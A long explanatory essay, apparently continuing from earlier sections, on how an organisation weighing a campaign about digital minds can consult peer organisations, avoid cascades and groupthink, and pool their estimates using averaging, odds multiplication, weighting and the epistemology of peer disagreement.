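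Most consultations are also much smaller than a team of 99. If a captain is right 80% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time, a majority of their independent votes is right only 75% of the time. It takes about a dozen others for the majority to beat the captain alone. But an organisation does not have to count its peers' answers equally. If it has an expert's answer and four independent answers from less expert peers, it can give the expert's more weight. If the four copied the expert, it has only one independent answer but may treat it as five. Private first judgements are therefore worth collecting even when one peer knows much more than the others.

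Under Skipper's final rule, voters should leave out outside advice only if the loss of independence outweighs the gain in accuracy. Following advice improves the votes and leaves them independent if each voter has a different, highly reliable adviser, but it makes the votes identical if all the voters share one adviser. In his intermediate example, 100 voters are each right 55% of the time, and each pair of voters shares an adviser who is right 90% of the time. The group is right about 82% of the time if the voters ignore their advisers and about 99.9% of the time if they follow them.

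The organisation can apply this rule only if it knows where the answers came from. If three peers warn that legislators will block a bill, and all three heard this from the same lobbyist, the organisation has only one warning to investigate. It should therefore ask each peer whose advice they relied on.

### Why watching others reveals so little

Instead of asking its peers, an organisation might look at what they do. For example, it could count how many have endorsed a plan and take a high count as strong evidence.

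Suppose organisations decide one after another, in public, whether to endorse a plan. Each has a private signal that is right 75% of the time. The first two follow their own signals. If both endorse the plan, the third should endorse it too, even if its own signal is unfavourable, because two favourable signals outweigh one unfavourable signal. Its endorsement therefore adds no information. The fourth is in the same position, and so is everyone after it. Economists call this an informational cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published a model of it in 1992, as did Banerjee.

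If each organisation follows its own signal when its evidence is evenly balanced, about 10% of these cascades settle on the wrong answer, however many organisations join in. When 15 organisations share their signals and follow the majority, they are wrong less than 2% of the time. An organisation that asks its peers in turn, and tells each one what the earlier ones said, can start a cascade too.

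People who keep learning and can change their minds still correct such mistakes very slowly, as Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014) show in *Rational Groupthink*. In their model, everyone receives a new private signal in every period, chooses an action and then sees what all the others chose. The signals are independent, and everyone reasons correctly from what they see. With normally distributed signals, a group of any size whose members see each other's actions but not each other's signals eventually makes more mistakes than four people who share their signals.

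If most people choose the wrong action early on, anyone who later receives evidence against it also sees everyone else still choosing it, and needs a very strong private signal to break away. The others are in the same position, so their continued agreement mostly reflects the first few choices. If a wrong consensus lasts long enough, each person's private signals will very probably point to the right action, even though they all still choose the wrong one. Harel and colleagues call this rational groupthink, because nobody in the model wants to conform.

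The comparison with four people applies to the long run. In a large group, the first round of actions can be very informative because nobody has copied anyone yet. To see how soon the loss begins, Harel and colleagues also consider groups in which each person's signal weakens as the group grows, so that the total information stays the same. If such a group is very large, everyone will almost certainly repeat the first round's majority choice in the second round and for many rounds afterwards. That choice is right at most about 84% of the time.

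Ten organisations that have avoided an issue for years may each have recent evidence that it is now worth taking up. Asking them directly could reveal this, but observing their behaviour would not.

### Experiments on seeing other people's estimates

People influence each other's answers even in trivial tasks. National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds* describes a test in which a researcher named King asked 82 people to guess the number of sweets in a jar. Their median guess was 751, and the true number was 752. Other groups first saw the previous guess, a random earlier guess or the average of the earlier guesses. Their medians ranged from 882 to 1,109, or 17% to 47% too high.

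Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They split 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders took place in Switzerland in 2006. Students answered each question five times and earned money for accurate estimates. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing, depending on the question.

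When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also tended to end up near the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident. This is dangerous for an organisation asking for advice, because five confident peers with almost the same estimate look like very strong evidence.

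The influence may have been less helpful than it could have been because Lorenz and colleagues showed students the arithmetic mean, which a few enormous guesses can distort. For Switzerland's population density, the mean of all the first estimates was 2,644 and the true figure was 184.

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, got a more favourable result with a different procedure. Students at the University of Pennsylvania answered 16 questions privately. They then had 90 seconds per question to discuss their estimates and reasons by text in groups of 8 to 10, and answered again privately. The second estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. Students who answered twice without discussion did not improve on any.

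The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Lorenz and colleagues looked at the accuracy of the group's combined estimate, and Gürçay and colleagues at the accuracy of individuals. The diversity prediction theorem, which *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) uses to explain when influence helps, connects the two:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the estimates

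The spread here is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. Suppose a campaign would win over 10 legislators, and two peers privately estimate 6 and 16. Their squared errors are 16 and 36, which average 26. Subtracting the spread of 25 leaves 1, the squared error of their average estimate of 11. If the peers talk and both settle on 11, each becomes much more accurate, but an organisation that averages their answers gains nothing. If they both settle on 14, their average squared error still falls from 26 to 16, but the squared error of their average estimate rises from 1 to 16.

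So the improvement that Gürçay and colleagues found is good news for people who will act on their own estimates, but weaker evidence that an organisation should replace its peers' first answers with their second ones. Gürçay and colleagues also suspected that the students in Zurich did poorly because they saw numbers without reasons, but their experiment had no group that saw only numbers.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI models estimated the number of plastic discs in a jar from photographs. Seeing other models' numbers made the estimates somewhat more accurate, but discussion helped more. The researchers say this matches earlier results with people.

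Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, offer a further reason for the conflicting results. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of influence depends on the first estimates. Discussion usually gives some people more influence than others. This tends to help when a few first estimates are wildly high, because it can stop them from dominating the average, but tends to do harm when the estimates are closer to a bell curve. An organisation can tell which pattern it has only by collecting estimates before discussion, and four or five peers will provide very little evidence of the pattern.

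### Facts that only one peer knows

Discussion has a second weakness, which affects facts more than estimates. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and Candidate B had four of each. When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups chose A, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong.

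Stasser and Titus then divided the facts among the students. In one version, each student read only two of A's good points but all four bad ones, and all four of B's good points but only one bad one. B looked better to each student, although each group of four together had every fact they needed to see that A was better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The groups tended to choose the candidate most of their members had preferred at the start, and the discussion mostly reinforced the views members had formed from incomplete information.

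Part of the explanation is probability. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four people in a group know will come up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to remember and mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

A later meta-analysis of 65 studies, by Lu and colleagues, confirmed the problem. Its main result, as summarised in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, was that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the facts. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts everybody already knew, but only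 discussion of unshared facts affected the quality of their decisions.

These were short exercises in which the experimenters decided who would know what. Peer organisations may have a better idea of what they know that others don't. Even so, the organisation should ask each peer in writing for facts that the others may not know, and combine the answers into one list before any discussion. A peer that writes alone also cannot just agree with the last speaker.

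### From private answers to discussion

The Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer proposed in 1963, combines these precautions. Participants send their judgements and reasons to a moderator, who shares them anonymously with everyone. Participants then revise their judgements, and the process repeats until they agree. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a powerful or respected participant. Gürçay and colleagues report that a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright found that Delphi did better than either separate individuals or ordinary group discussion in most studies. They also cite a 1974 study by Best in which a Delphi group given reasons as well as numbers was more accurate than one given only numbers.

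A consultation can use the same method, but one round of revision is enough because the organisation does not need its peers to agree. Repeated rounds put pressure on a peer with an unusual view, who may be the only one who knows the crucial fact. With only a few participants, the moderator may also have to remove details that would reveal who wrote what.

Even a careful exchange can make answers worse. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) tested teams of AI agents that had to identify which part of their system had caused a failure. Each agent wrote an assessment and then voted privately, either immediately or after reading everyone else's assessment. In a simulated trading firm with 12 agents, reading the other assessments reduced accuracy from 85% to 36% with one language model and from 83% to 34% with another. With a third model, accuracy fell by 13 percentage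 points. Teams using the first two models were never unanimous when they voted immediately, but were unanimous in 55% and 43% of cases after reading the other assessments.

The agents had converged on the most visible suspect. The firm's data contained a strange but harmless error, financial results dated in the future, and most of the assessments mentioned it. Agents that voted alone usually ignored this error and named the real fault, but those that had read the other assessments often also named the analyst who had used the faulty data. That analyst then received as many votes as the real culprit.

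On the other two sets of tests, sharing the assessments made little difference to accuracy. In the trading firm, letting the agents question each other before voting recovered some of the lost accuracy with two of the models, but independent votes were still better. In a simulated rehabilitation clinic, the questioning reduced accuracy by a further 13 to 16 points. All the agents in a team used the same language model, so they may have been easier to mislead together than separate organisations would be.

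The tasks in these experiments differed from those in the experiments where discussion helped, which may explain the apparent contradiction. When people discuss the height of a building, somebody may remember a fact that settles the matter. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues point out that tracing a failure offers no such checkable answer for a discussion to converge on. Predicting the effects of a political campaign is more like tracing a failure. The organisation should therefore keep the first estimates, and ask any peer that changes its estimate to name the fact or argument that changed it. Learning that the cost figures left out legal fees is a good reason to change an estimate, but the impression that everyone else is worried adds no information.

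### When peers have reason to shade their answers

The discussion so far has assumed that peers say what they really think. Lorenz and colleagues designed the payments in their estimation experiments so that no student could gain by misleading the others. Peer organisations, however, may have reasons not to be candid. One may want the same grant or plan to launch its own campaign first. Another may praise a bad plan to avoid offending a friend.

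A small distortion by one peer can be enough to stop an action. Suppose five honest readings would average +0.3. A peer that wants to stop the action can bring the average below zero by reporting slightly more than 1.5 below its true reading. If the organisation suspects this and discounts all low readings, it will also discount the honest ones.

Venkatesh (2018), in *On Information Aggregation in International Alliances*, analyses a similar problem among countries planning a joint military operation. Each country has some private information about how much force is needed. They all send public messages, which take no effort to send and can't be checked, and then each decides how much to contribute. Some want a stronger response than others, whatever the facts. Venkatesh proves that they will all report truthfully only if each country's preference is close enough to the group's average. A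 very hawkish country may hide evidence that little force is needed, and a very dovish one may hide evidence that a lot is needed.

In his model, honesty is easier when countries have a wide range of possible contributions. A country that can adjust its own contribution to get the result it wants has no need to mislead its allies. A peer organisation often cannot do this, because its answer may be its only influence on the decision. A peer with different goals therefore has more reason to exaggerate.

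The organisation should therefore ask for overall estimates mainly from peers whose goals are close to its own. A rival can still be a good source of facts, because the organisation can check them. It can check a claim that a committee chair opposed a similar bill last year, but not a rival's general feeling that the time is wrong. An answer that goes against a peer's own interest deserves particular attention, for example when a competitor for the same grant calls the plan excellent. Asking each peer what it stands to gain or lose makes such answers easier to recognise.

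### A sample request

An advocacy organisation considering the digital minds campaign could send each peer on its list the following letter. It presents campaigning and waiting as equal options and does not say which one the organisation prefers.

> We are deciding whether to start a national campaign on the treatment of digital minds this year or wait at least two years. A one-page description of both options is attached. We are sending the same questions to five organisations and would be grateful for a written reply by 20 March. Please do not discuss your answers with the others until then. (1) Have you considered a campaign like this before? If so, what did you decide, and why? (2) How much better or worse would it be to start this year than to wait, on a scale from −10 (much worse) to +10 (much better)? Please give the judgement you formed before hearing anyone else's view. If discussion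 has since changed your mind, please give both answers. (3) What are your main reasons? Which facts do you know that other organisations may not, and how could we check them? (4) Whose advice or research did you rely on? (5) What would your organisation gain or lose under each option? When all the replies are in, we will circulate the estimates and reasons without names, arrange a discussion and ask you for a second private estimate. We will make the final decision ourselves.

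## Checking the reasoning and combining the estimates

Once its peers have replied, the organisation can use their reasons to look for mistakes in its own evaluation (error reduction) and combine the private estimates to work out what everybody's evidence implies together (pooling). It should look for mistakes first, because an evaluation based on a wrong figure will distort any average that includes it.

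### Looking for mistakes

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* recommends that, before acting on a favourable evaluation, people double-check the inputs, look for considerations the evaluation omits, go through the reasoning and repeat the evaluation by a different method. It also recommends a pre-mortem, in which people imagine that the plan has failed and ask how it happened.

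For the campaign on digital minds, checking the inputs might mean finding the poll behind a claim about public support and reading the question the pollsters asked. One serious omission might be the response of the AI companies, which could outspend the organisation on lobbying. If the organisation added up the campaign's likely effects on individual legislators, it could make a second estimate from how earlier campaigns on unfamiliar subjects turned out. For the pre-mortem, each member of staff would imagine it is two years later and the campaign has set the cause back, then write down the most likely reason.

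Outside reviewers are useful because people favour their own ideas. The post adds that a blind spot may have allowed somebody to think of the idea, and will then probably hide the flaw from them too. A reviewer should still give a private estimate before starting, because after a day with the organisation's spreadsheet it will have absorbed some of the organisation's assumptions.

When a reviewer finds a mistake, the organisation should correct its reading. For example, if the plan counted a benefit twice, the correction might lower the reading from +1.2 to +0.3. But the organisation should not lower its reading merely because its peers' readings are lower. Pooling already accounts for that difference, so adjusting for it beforehand would count it twice.

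The post illustrates the value of review with the ten organisations that each judge wrongly 10% of the time. It assumes that internal review would cut this error rate by 3 percentage points and outside review by another 4, though nobody knows how much a real review would achieve. On these assumptions, the two reviews together would raise the chance that none of the ten acts wrongly from 35% to 74%. The table shows the chance that at least one organisation acts wrongly, for groups of ten and thirty.

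| Error rate of each organisation | Ten organisations | Thirty organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no review) | 65% | 96% |
| 7% (internal review) | 52% | 89% |
| 3% (internal and outside review) | 26% | 60% |

Better individual judgement lowers the risk from the unilateralist's curse, but the risk still grows with the number of organisations. If about 35 organisations are each wrong only 3% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is 65%, the same as for ten careless organisations.

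Pooling works differently because every organisation acts on the same estimate, so only one judgement can be wrong, however many organisations could act. Suppose that in the five-organisation example, with V = −1, careful checking halves each organisation's typical error from 1 to 0.5. If the five still decide separately, at least one takes the harmful action 11% of the time. If they skip the checking but act on the average of their five estimates, they take the harmful action only 1.3% of the time. The average has a typical error of 0.45, only slightly below 0.5, so most of the improvement comes from replacing five decisions with one.

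The full reduction in risk requires all five organisations to use the pooled estimate. If only the organisation that asked uses it, and the other four still act on their own estimates, the risk falls only from 58% to about 50%. The organisation that asked should therefore send the pooled estimate to everyone who answered.

### From five readings to one estimate

In the five-organisation example the calculation is short. With n independent readings,

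estimate = sum of the readings / (n + 1)

The extra 1 represents the prior, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and so has the same effect as one more reading of exactly 0. It pulls the estimate towards 0, but less strongly as real readings accumulate. The remaining uncertainty about V has a standard deviation of 1/√(n + 1).

Suppose the organisation's own reading is +1.2 and its four peers report −0.4, −0.9, +0.1 and −0.6. The table adds them one at a time.

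| Reading added | Sum so far | Estimate | Chance that the action is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.2 (its own) | +1.2 | +0.60 | 80% |
| −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.27 | 68% |
| −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.03 | 48% |
| +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 50% |
| −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.10 | 40% |

The plan looked clearly worthwhile at first, but the organisation should now drop it, even though no single peer proved it wrong. The last row would be the same whatever order the replies came in. The decision is close, however, so one new fact could reverse it.

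Evidence from real forecasts supports combining estimates, although it comes from larger crowds. *Kairosis* (2024) examines 650 questions on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, with an average of 893 forecasts per question. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Individual forecasts averaged 0.179, and the median forecasts averaged 0.138.

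An organisation can also examine the disagreements before combining the numbers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that makes ten separate forecasts for each question. Averaging them gave a Brier score of 0.1140. When another AI model read the ten forecasts and reasoned to a final one, the score was worse, at 0.1168. The best result, 0.1125, came from a model that identified what the forecasts disagreed about, searched for evidence on those points, and departed from the average only when it was highly confident. The differences are small and the ten forecasts came from one system, but the result suggests that an organisation should also keep the calculated estimate unless it has checked a disputed fact and found the answer.

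### Peers of unequal reliability

So far we have assumed that all five organisations are equally reliable. If they are not, each reading should have a weight of 1 divided by the square of its typical error. A peer with a typical error of 0.5 gets a weight of 4, and one with a typical error of 2 gets a weight of 1/4. The prior keeps its weight of 1.

estimate = sum of (weight × reading) / (1 + sum of the weights)

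Suppose the peer that reported −0.9 has worked on similar campaigns for years and has a typical error of 0.5, while the peer that reported +0.1 is new to the subject and has a typical error of 2. The weighted sum is then 1.2 − 0.4 − 3.6 + 0.025 − 0.6 = −3.375, and the weights, including the prior's, add up to 8.25. Dividing the sum by the total weight gives an estimate of −0.41, and the chance that the action is good falls to 12%.

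The weights can also favour the organisation that asks. If it is the expert, with a typical error of 0.5, and the other four are ordinary peers, the original readings give an estimate of +0.33 and an 84% chance that the action is good, down from 98% before it asked. It should still go ahead, even though three of the four answers were unfavourable.

Nobody knows these typical errors exactly, but the spread of the answers provides a rough check. If independent peers differ by much more than the organisation expected, their errors are larger than it assumed. Agreement is less informative, because peers with the same biases will also agree.

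Wrongly treating an ordinary peer as an expert does more damage than failing to recognise an expert. Suppose V = −1 and the organisation acts if the weighted average of five readings is positive. If one peer has a typical error of 0.5, giving it the same weight as the others instead of four times as much raises the chance of a mistake from 0.2% to 0.8%. If all five are ordinary, giving one of them four times the weight of each of the others raises the chance from 1.3% to 3.7%. An organisation without a good record of its peers' past judgements should therefore keep the weights fairly equal.

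The organisation should also hesitate to discard the answers of peers who seem less able. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) tests this with thirty forecasts per question from forecasting tournaments. It ranks the forecasts by measures such as the forecaster's past accuracy and the quality of the written explanation, then combines only the best ten or twenty. This selection did not consistently improve the combined forecast. A weaker forecast can still help if its errors differ from the others'.

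### Combining yes-or-no answers

Some peers will say only whether they are for or against an action. Suppose the action was equally likely to be good or bad before anyone investigated, and each organisation judges it correctly 75% of the time in either case.

Such answers are easiest to combine as odds, meaning the chance that the action is good divided by the chance that it is bad. An organisation is three times as likely to favour a good action as a bad one (75% against 25%), so each yes multiplies the odds by 3 and each no divides them by 3. The odds start at 1 to 1, and the organisation's own favourable judgement raises them to 3 to 1, or 75%. If it asks one peer and hears no, the odds return to 1 to 1, or 50%. If it asks four peers and all say no, the odds fall to 1 to 27, or about 4%.

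Only the difference between the number of yeses and noes affects the result. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of jurors who judge independently and are each right 80% of the time. Ten unanimous votes from them are exactly as convincing as 1,010 votes against 1,000. In practice, though, a split that close would be a reason to doubt the 80% figure, because jurors that reliable would normally divide about 1,600 to 400.

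A peer's reliability again determines how much weight its judgement carries. A peer that is right 90% of the time changes the odds by a factor of 9, as much as two peers that are right 75% of the time. A peer that is right 60% of the time changes them by a factor of only 1.5.

A yes and a no from the same peer may also deserve different weights. If a peer approves of 90% of good plans but also 60% of bad ones, its yes multiplies the odds that a plan is good by only 1.5, but its no divides them by 4. Easwaran and colleagues make a similar adjustment for a basketball fan who is always too hopeful about the team. If they would expect the fan to say 60% even without evidence, they treat 60% as neutral and count only a higher figure as good news.

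A bare yes or no also doesn't show how good or bad the action might be. A 90% chance that an action is good justifies taking it only if the possible harm is less than nine times the possible benefit, so numerical estimates are more useful.

### Why two 75% judgements can justify 90%

Averaging the organisations' probabilities instead of multiplying their odds can greatly overstate the chance that the action is good. With one yes and four noes, the five organisations would put that chance at 75%, 25%, 25%, 25% and 25%. The average is 35%, while multiplying the odds gives the correct figure of 4%.

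The difference also appears when everyone agrees. Suppose two organisations with independent evidence are each 75% confident that an action is good. Their average is 75%, as if the second opinion had added nothing. But the chance that both judge correctly is 9/16, and the chance that both are wrong is 1/16, so when they agree, they are right nine times out of ten. Each was only 75% confident because its evidence might have been misleading, and both sets of evidence are much less likely to be misleading in the same direction.

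Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy, meaning that the combined probability can lie outside the range of the individual ones. They take an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident about a drug dose and asks an equally qualified colleague, who independently arrives at 96% for the same dose. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident, although the colleague has just confirmed the dose. Multiplying the odds gives 99.9%. For two probabilities p and q, the rule is

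combined probability = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

The formula treats the two people identically, so giving a peer equal weight does not have to mean taking the midpoint of the two probabilities. A peer whose estimate is exactly 50% leaves the other's probability unchanged. If one organisation is at 40% and the other at 90%, both should move to 86%, because 90% is much further from 50% than 40%.

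Multiplying odds also avoids a problem with averaging, where the result can depend on the order in which answers arrive. An organisation that starts at 30% and moves halfway towards each answer ends at 60% if it hears 50% and then 80%, but at 52.5% if it hears them in the opposite order. Multiplying the odds gives 63% in either order. Pettigrew and Weisberg show in *Jeffrey Pooling* that this is the only standard pooling rule for which the order never matters, given one common method of updating a person's other beliefs to reflect the change.

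The same rule works for more than two options. The organisation multiplies the probabilities that the peers give each option, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. This can favour a compromise. Suppose the options are to campaign now, lobby quietly or wait. One organisation gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of being the best choice, and another gives 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The combined probabilities are 30%, 40% and 30%, so quiet lobbying is rated most likely to be best, although neither organisation ranked it first.

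### When synergy goes too far

Synergy depends on independent evidence. Easwaran and colleagues describe two meteorologists who study the same weather data. The data support a chance of rain of either 60% or 40%, and each meteorologist is 75% sure of having interpreted them correctly. Suppose both favour the higher figure, so each puts the chance of rain at 55%. Their agreement makes it 90% likely that they read the data correctly, which raises the chance of rain to 58%. However many meteorologists agreed, it could never pass 60%, because they would all be interpreting the same data. Similarly, two organisations that have read the same report can reduce the risk of misinterpreting it and become more confident about what it implies, but they have no new facts to pool.

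Multiplying can also exaggerate when the outcome depends partly on chance. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two people who draw a coin from an urn. The coin is either fair or lands heads two-thirds of the time, and each person, using separate evidence about the urn, puts the chance of heads at 60%. Multiplying the odds would give 69%, which is impossible because even the biased coin lands heads only 67% of the time. The two should instead combine their opinions about which coin they have. Each must be 60% confident that it is the biased one, so together they should be 69% confident of that, and the chance of heads is about 62%. (Easwaran and colleagues print 63%, but their figures give 62%.)

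A campaign can also fail through bad luck. The organisation should therefore combine its peers' views on what determines success, such as whether a committee chair is open to persuasion, and then work out the chance of success from the combined view. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes a result by Dietrich that supports this approach. When opinions are about objective chances, multiplying them in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own, even if one never hears what it was.

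### Correcting an average that is too cautious

Forecasters often average their estimates and then move the result closer to 0% or 100%, which is called extremising. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains why this can help. Probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors near either end mostly push the average towards the middle. Each forecaster also allows for what they do not know, which makes their estimate more cautious than the group's combined information would justify.

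The right correction depends on how much of the evidence is new. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) compares two experts who each see a coin land heads and put the chance of another head at 2/3. The combined estimate should stay at 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but it should be higher if they saw different flips. It would then be 3/4, assuming every degree of bias in the coin was equally likely to begin with.

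In the five-organisation example we can calculate the correction exactly. Suppose the peers report their estimates, which are half their readings because of the prior. The five estimates are +0.6, −0.2, −0.45, +0.05 and −0.3, and their average is −0.06. The correct pooled estimate is −0.1, so the organisation should multiply the average by 5/3. For n independent organisations the factor is 2n/(n + 1), which approaches 2 as n grows. If all five had relied on the same reading, their estimates would be identical and would need no correction.

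Research on forecasting reaches similar conclusions. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) models forecasters whose information partly overlaps, and finds that the best amount of extremising depends on the overlap. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) reports that even the best weighted average of numerical forecasts was under-confident, especially when the forecasters used very different information.

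More recently, *AIA Forecaster* averaged the logarithms of the odds and multiplied the result by √3 (about 1.73), a factor that Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022. This improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1085, and a closely related method reached 0.1076. The factor turns a combined forecast of 60% into 67%, which improves the expected score only if events forecast at 60% happen more than about 63% of the time. If the group is on the wrong side of 50%, extremising makes its error worse.

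These ten forecasts came from one AI system, so the improvement may come more from the system's tendency to give cautious forecasts than from independent evidence. A fixed factor of 1.73 would be risky for five organisations that talk to each other every week. Unless the organisation has good reason to think its peers used different information, it should treat the plain average as the cautious estimate and the product of the odds as the bold one, and check whether both lead to the same decision.

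Even good individual forecasts can be hard to combine without a record of past cases. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) gives an example with two weather forecasters. Each is calibrated, meaning, for instance, that it rains on a third of the days they give a 1/3 chance of rain. One gives 1/3 for the first two-thirds of a period and 2/3 for the rest. The other gives 2/3 for the first third of the period and 1/3 for the rest. For both to be calibrated, it must rain on two-thirds of the days when they disagree and never when both give 1/3. Averaging their forecasts gives a probability of 1/2 when they disagree and 1/3 when both give 1/3. Multiplying the odds gives 1/2 and 1/5 for the same days.

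### Counting the same evidence twice

Pooled estimates can also be too confident, usually because some evidence is counted more than once. Even professionals can easily make this mistake. *Overstating the evidence* (2009), a commentary on medical research, gives examples from leading journals of analyses that combined several studies and counted some of them twice.

The shared prior is the easiest thing to count repeatedly. Easwaran and colleagues imagine three friends in Southern California who all know that 80% of days there are sunny. None has seen a forecast for Saturday, so each puts the chance of sun at 80%. Multiplying their odds gives 64 to 1, or 98%, although nobody has learned anything about Saturday. The remedy is to divide the prior back out:

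combined odds = product of everyone's odds / (prior odds)^(n − 1)

With prior odds of 4 to 1 and three people, this gives 64/16, which is 4 to 1, or 80% again.

Averaging can hide the same mistake and even reverse a decision. Suppose actions of a certain type usually do slight harm, so the prior has a mean of −0.5 instead of 0, and five independent readings average +0.3. The correct estimate is (−0.5 + 1.5)/6, or about +0.17, so the action is worth taking. If each organisation first combines its own reading with the prior and the five then average their estimates, the result is −0.1. This counts the prior five times and leads the group to reject an action worth taking. To avoid this, the organisation should ask each peer what it would have expected of such an action before looking at the details, and how far the details changed its view.

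Conversations between peers can cause a similar problem. In another example from Easwaran and colleagues, one person is 80% confident and two others are each 60% confident, all on independent evidence. Together they should be 90% confident. But if the other two talk first, each moves to 69%, and if the first person then treats those two estimates as independent, he or she reaches 95%. The first person can correct this by giving each 69% estimate half weight (taking the square root of its odds), because both estimates now contain the same evidence.

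This works only if the organisation knows that the two have talked. *Tell Me Why* (2025) cites a result by Kong and Schoenebeck that people can combine all their information just by exchanging beliefs, if their evidence is independent given the truth. When their sources overlap, the numbers alone may not be enough, and the organisation also needs the reasons and sources behind them.

### Discounting for the curse only once

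The last double count is specific to the unilateralist's curse. An organisation that cannot consult anyone should require a high reading before it acts, because the others' inaction suggests that they had doubts. Once all the others have reported their readings, the pooled estimate includes those doubts, so the organisation should act if the estimate is positive, without a further discount. Bostrom and colleagues describe the same policy as acting on the group's best joint estimate.

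Suppose the five readings are +1.2, +0.5, −0.3, +0.4 and +0.2. The combined estimate is +0.33 and the chance that the action is good is 79%, so the group should go ahead. The average reading is +0.4, far below the threshold of 1.13 that suits five organisations that cannot communicate. If the group applied that threshold to its average, it would miss a good action with V = +1 about 61% of the time, compared with 1.3% for a threshold of zero.

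The discount is still necessary for capable organisations that nobody asked. Suppose three more organisations examined the same action and did nothing, although they would have acted on any positive reading. All three must have had negative readings, which lowers the estimate from +0.33 to about −0.06 and the chance that the action is good from 79% to 44%. If the three had never considered the action, the estimate would stay at +0.33.

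## How much weight a peer's disagreement deserves

To combine estimates, an organisation has to know how reliable each peer is, but it often has no record of their past judgements. Sometimes its only evidence that a peer is wrong is that the peer disagrees. If it discounts peers for that reason, it could dismiss any objection, including correct ones. For example, an organisation that has studied a plan for months and expects it to work may think a peer that expects it to fail is mistaken.

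### Splitting a restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes a case in which five friends agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. Christensen works out in his head that each owes $43, but one of his friends gets $45. The two have done this many times and usually agree, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Neither is unusually tired or confident tonight, and neither has drunk more wine than usual. Christensen thinks he should now treat $43 and $45 as about equally likely.

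On the equal-weight view, people should give an epistemic peer's opinion as much weight as their own. Elga (2006) states this more exactly in *Reflection and Disagreement*. Suppose that, before considering a question, a person estimates how likely they are to be right if they and an adviser disagree. If they then do disagree, the person's confidence that they are right should equal that estimate. For a peer, it is 50%. If the person expected the adviser to be right in 80% of disagreements, they should be 80% confident that the adviser is right.

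The view relies on a principle of independence, under which people must set aside the disputed reasoning when judging who is more likely to have made the mistake. Christensen can't use his answer of $43 as evidence that his friend is wrong, since she disputes that figure, but he can point out that she has had three glasses of wine. He argues similarly that if two watches of the same make have been equally reliable so far, and one shows 4:10 and the other 4:20, wearing one of them is no reason to trust it more.

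Elga's main argument for the view imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. They begin as peers. Suppose one friend is 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, that friend will believe the other was wrong in about 70 of them, and will conclude that the other is clearly the worse judge. This is absurd because the friend has no race results to support that conclusion.

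An organisation can apply the principle by writing down, before it reads the replies, how likely each peer is to be right if the peer and the organisation disagree. Afterwards it should change these estimates only for reasons that do not assume its own conclusion is correct, such as learning that a peer read an old draft of the plan.

When two organisations have read the same evidence and disagree about what it shows, the equal weight view suggests taking the midpoint of their estimates, but they should use the pooling formulas if their evidence is separate. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What is the "Equal Weight View"?*, found that the most obvious ways to turn the view into a rule for probabilities do not work. The view is more useful as a guide to whom to trust than as an instruction to average.

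### Answers that look absurd

If the friend at the restaurant says that each person owes $450, more than the whole bill, it seems silly for Christensen to treat $43 and $450 as equally likely. Extreme disagreement therefore looks like evidence that the other person is not a peer, at least on this occasion.

Christensen agrees that he should hardly change his mind, but he doesn't think high confidence alone justifies this. He imagines a lottery with a million tickets, each carrying three numbers whose sum is its entry in the draw. He adds up the numbers on a friend's ticket and finds that it has lost. She adds them up and finds that it has won. Before she told him her result, he could reasonably have been 99.9999% sure that the ticket had lost, but he should now be much less sure. If each of them gets one sum in a hundred wrong, and a wrong total is equally likely to be any of a million numbers,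 the chance that she has won is about 50%.

The difference is how the two people reached their answers. Both used mental arithmetic for the lottery ticket, and they are equally bad at it. Christensen can also check the $450 answer much more reliably, because one share can't be larger than the whole bill, and he has no reason to think that his friend made this check. He therefore trusts himself because he used a better method, and he can judge that without assuming that his answer is right.

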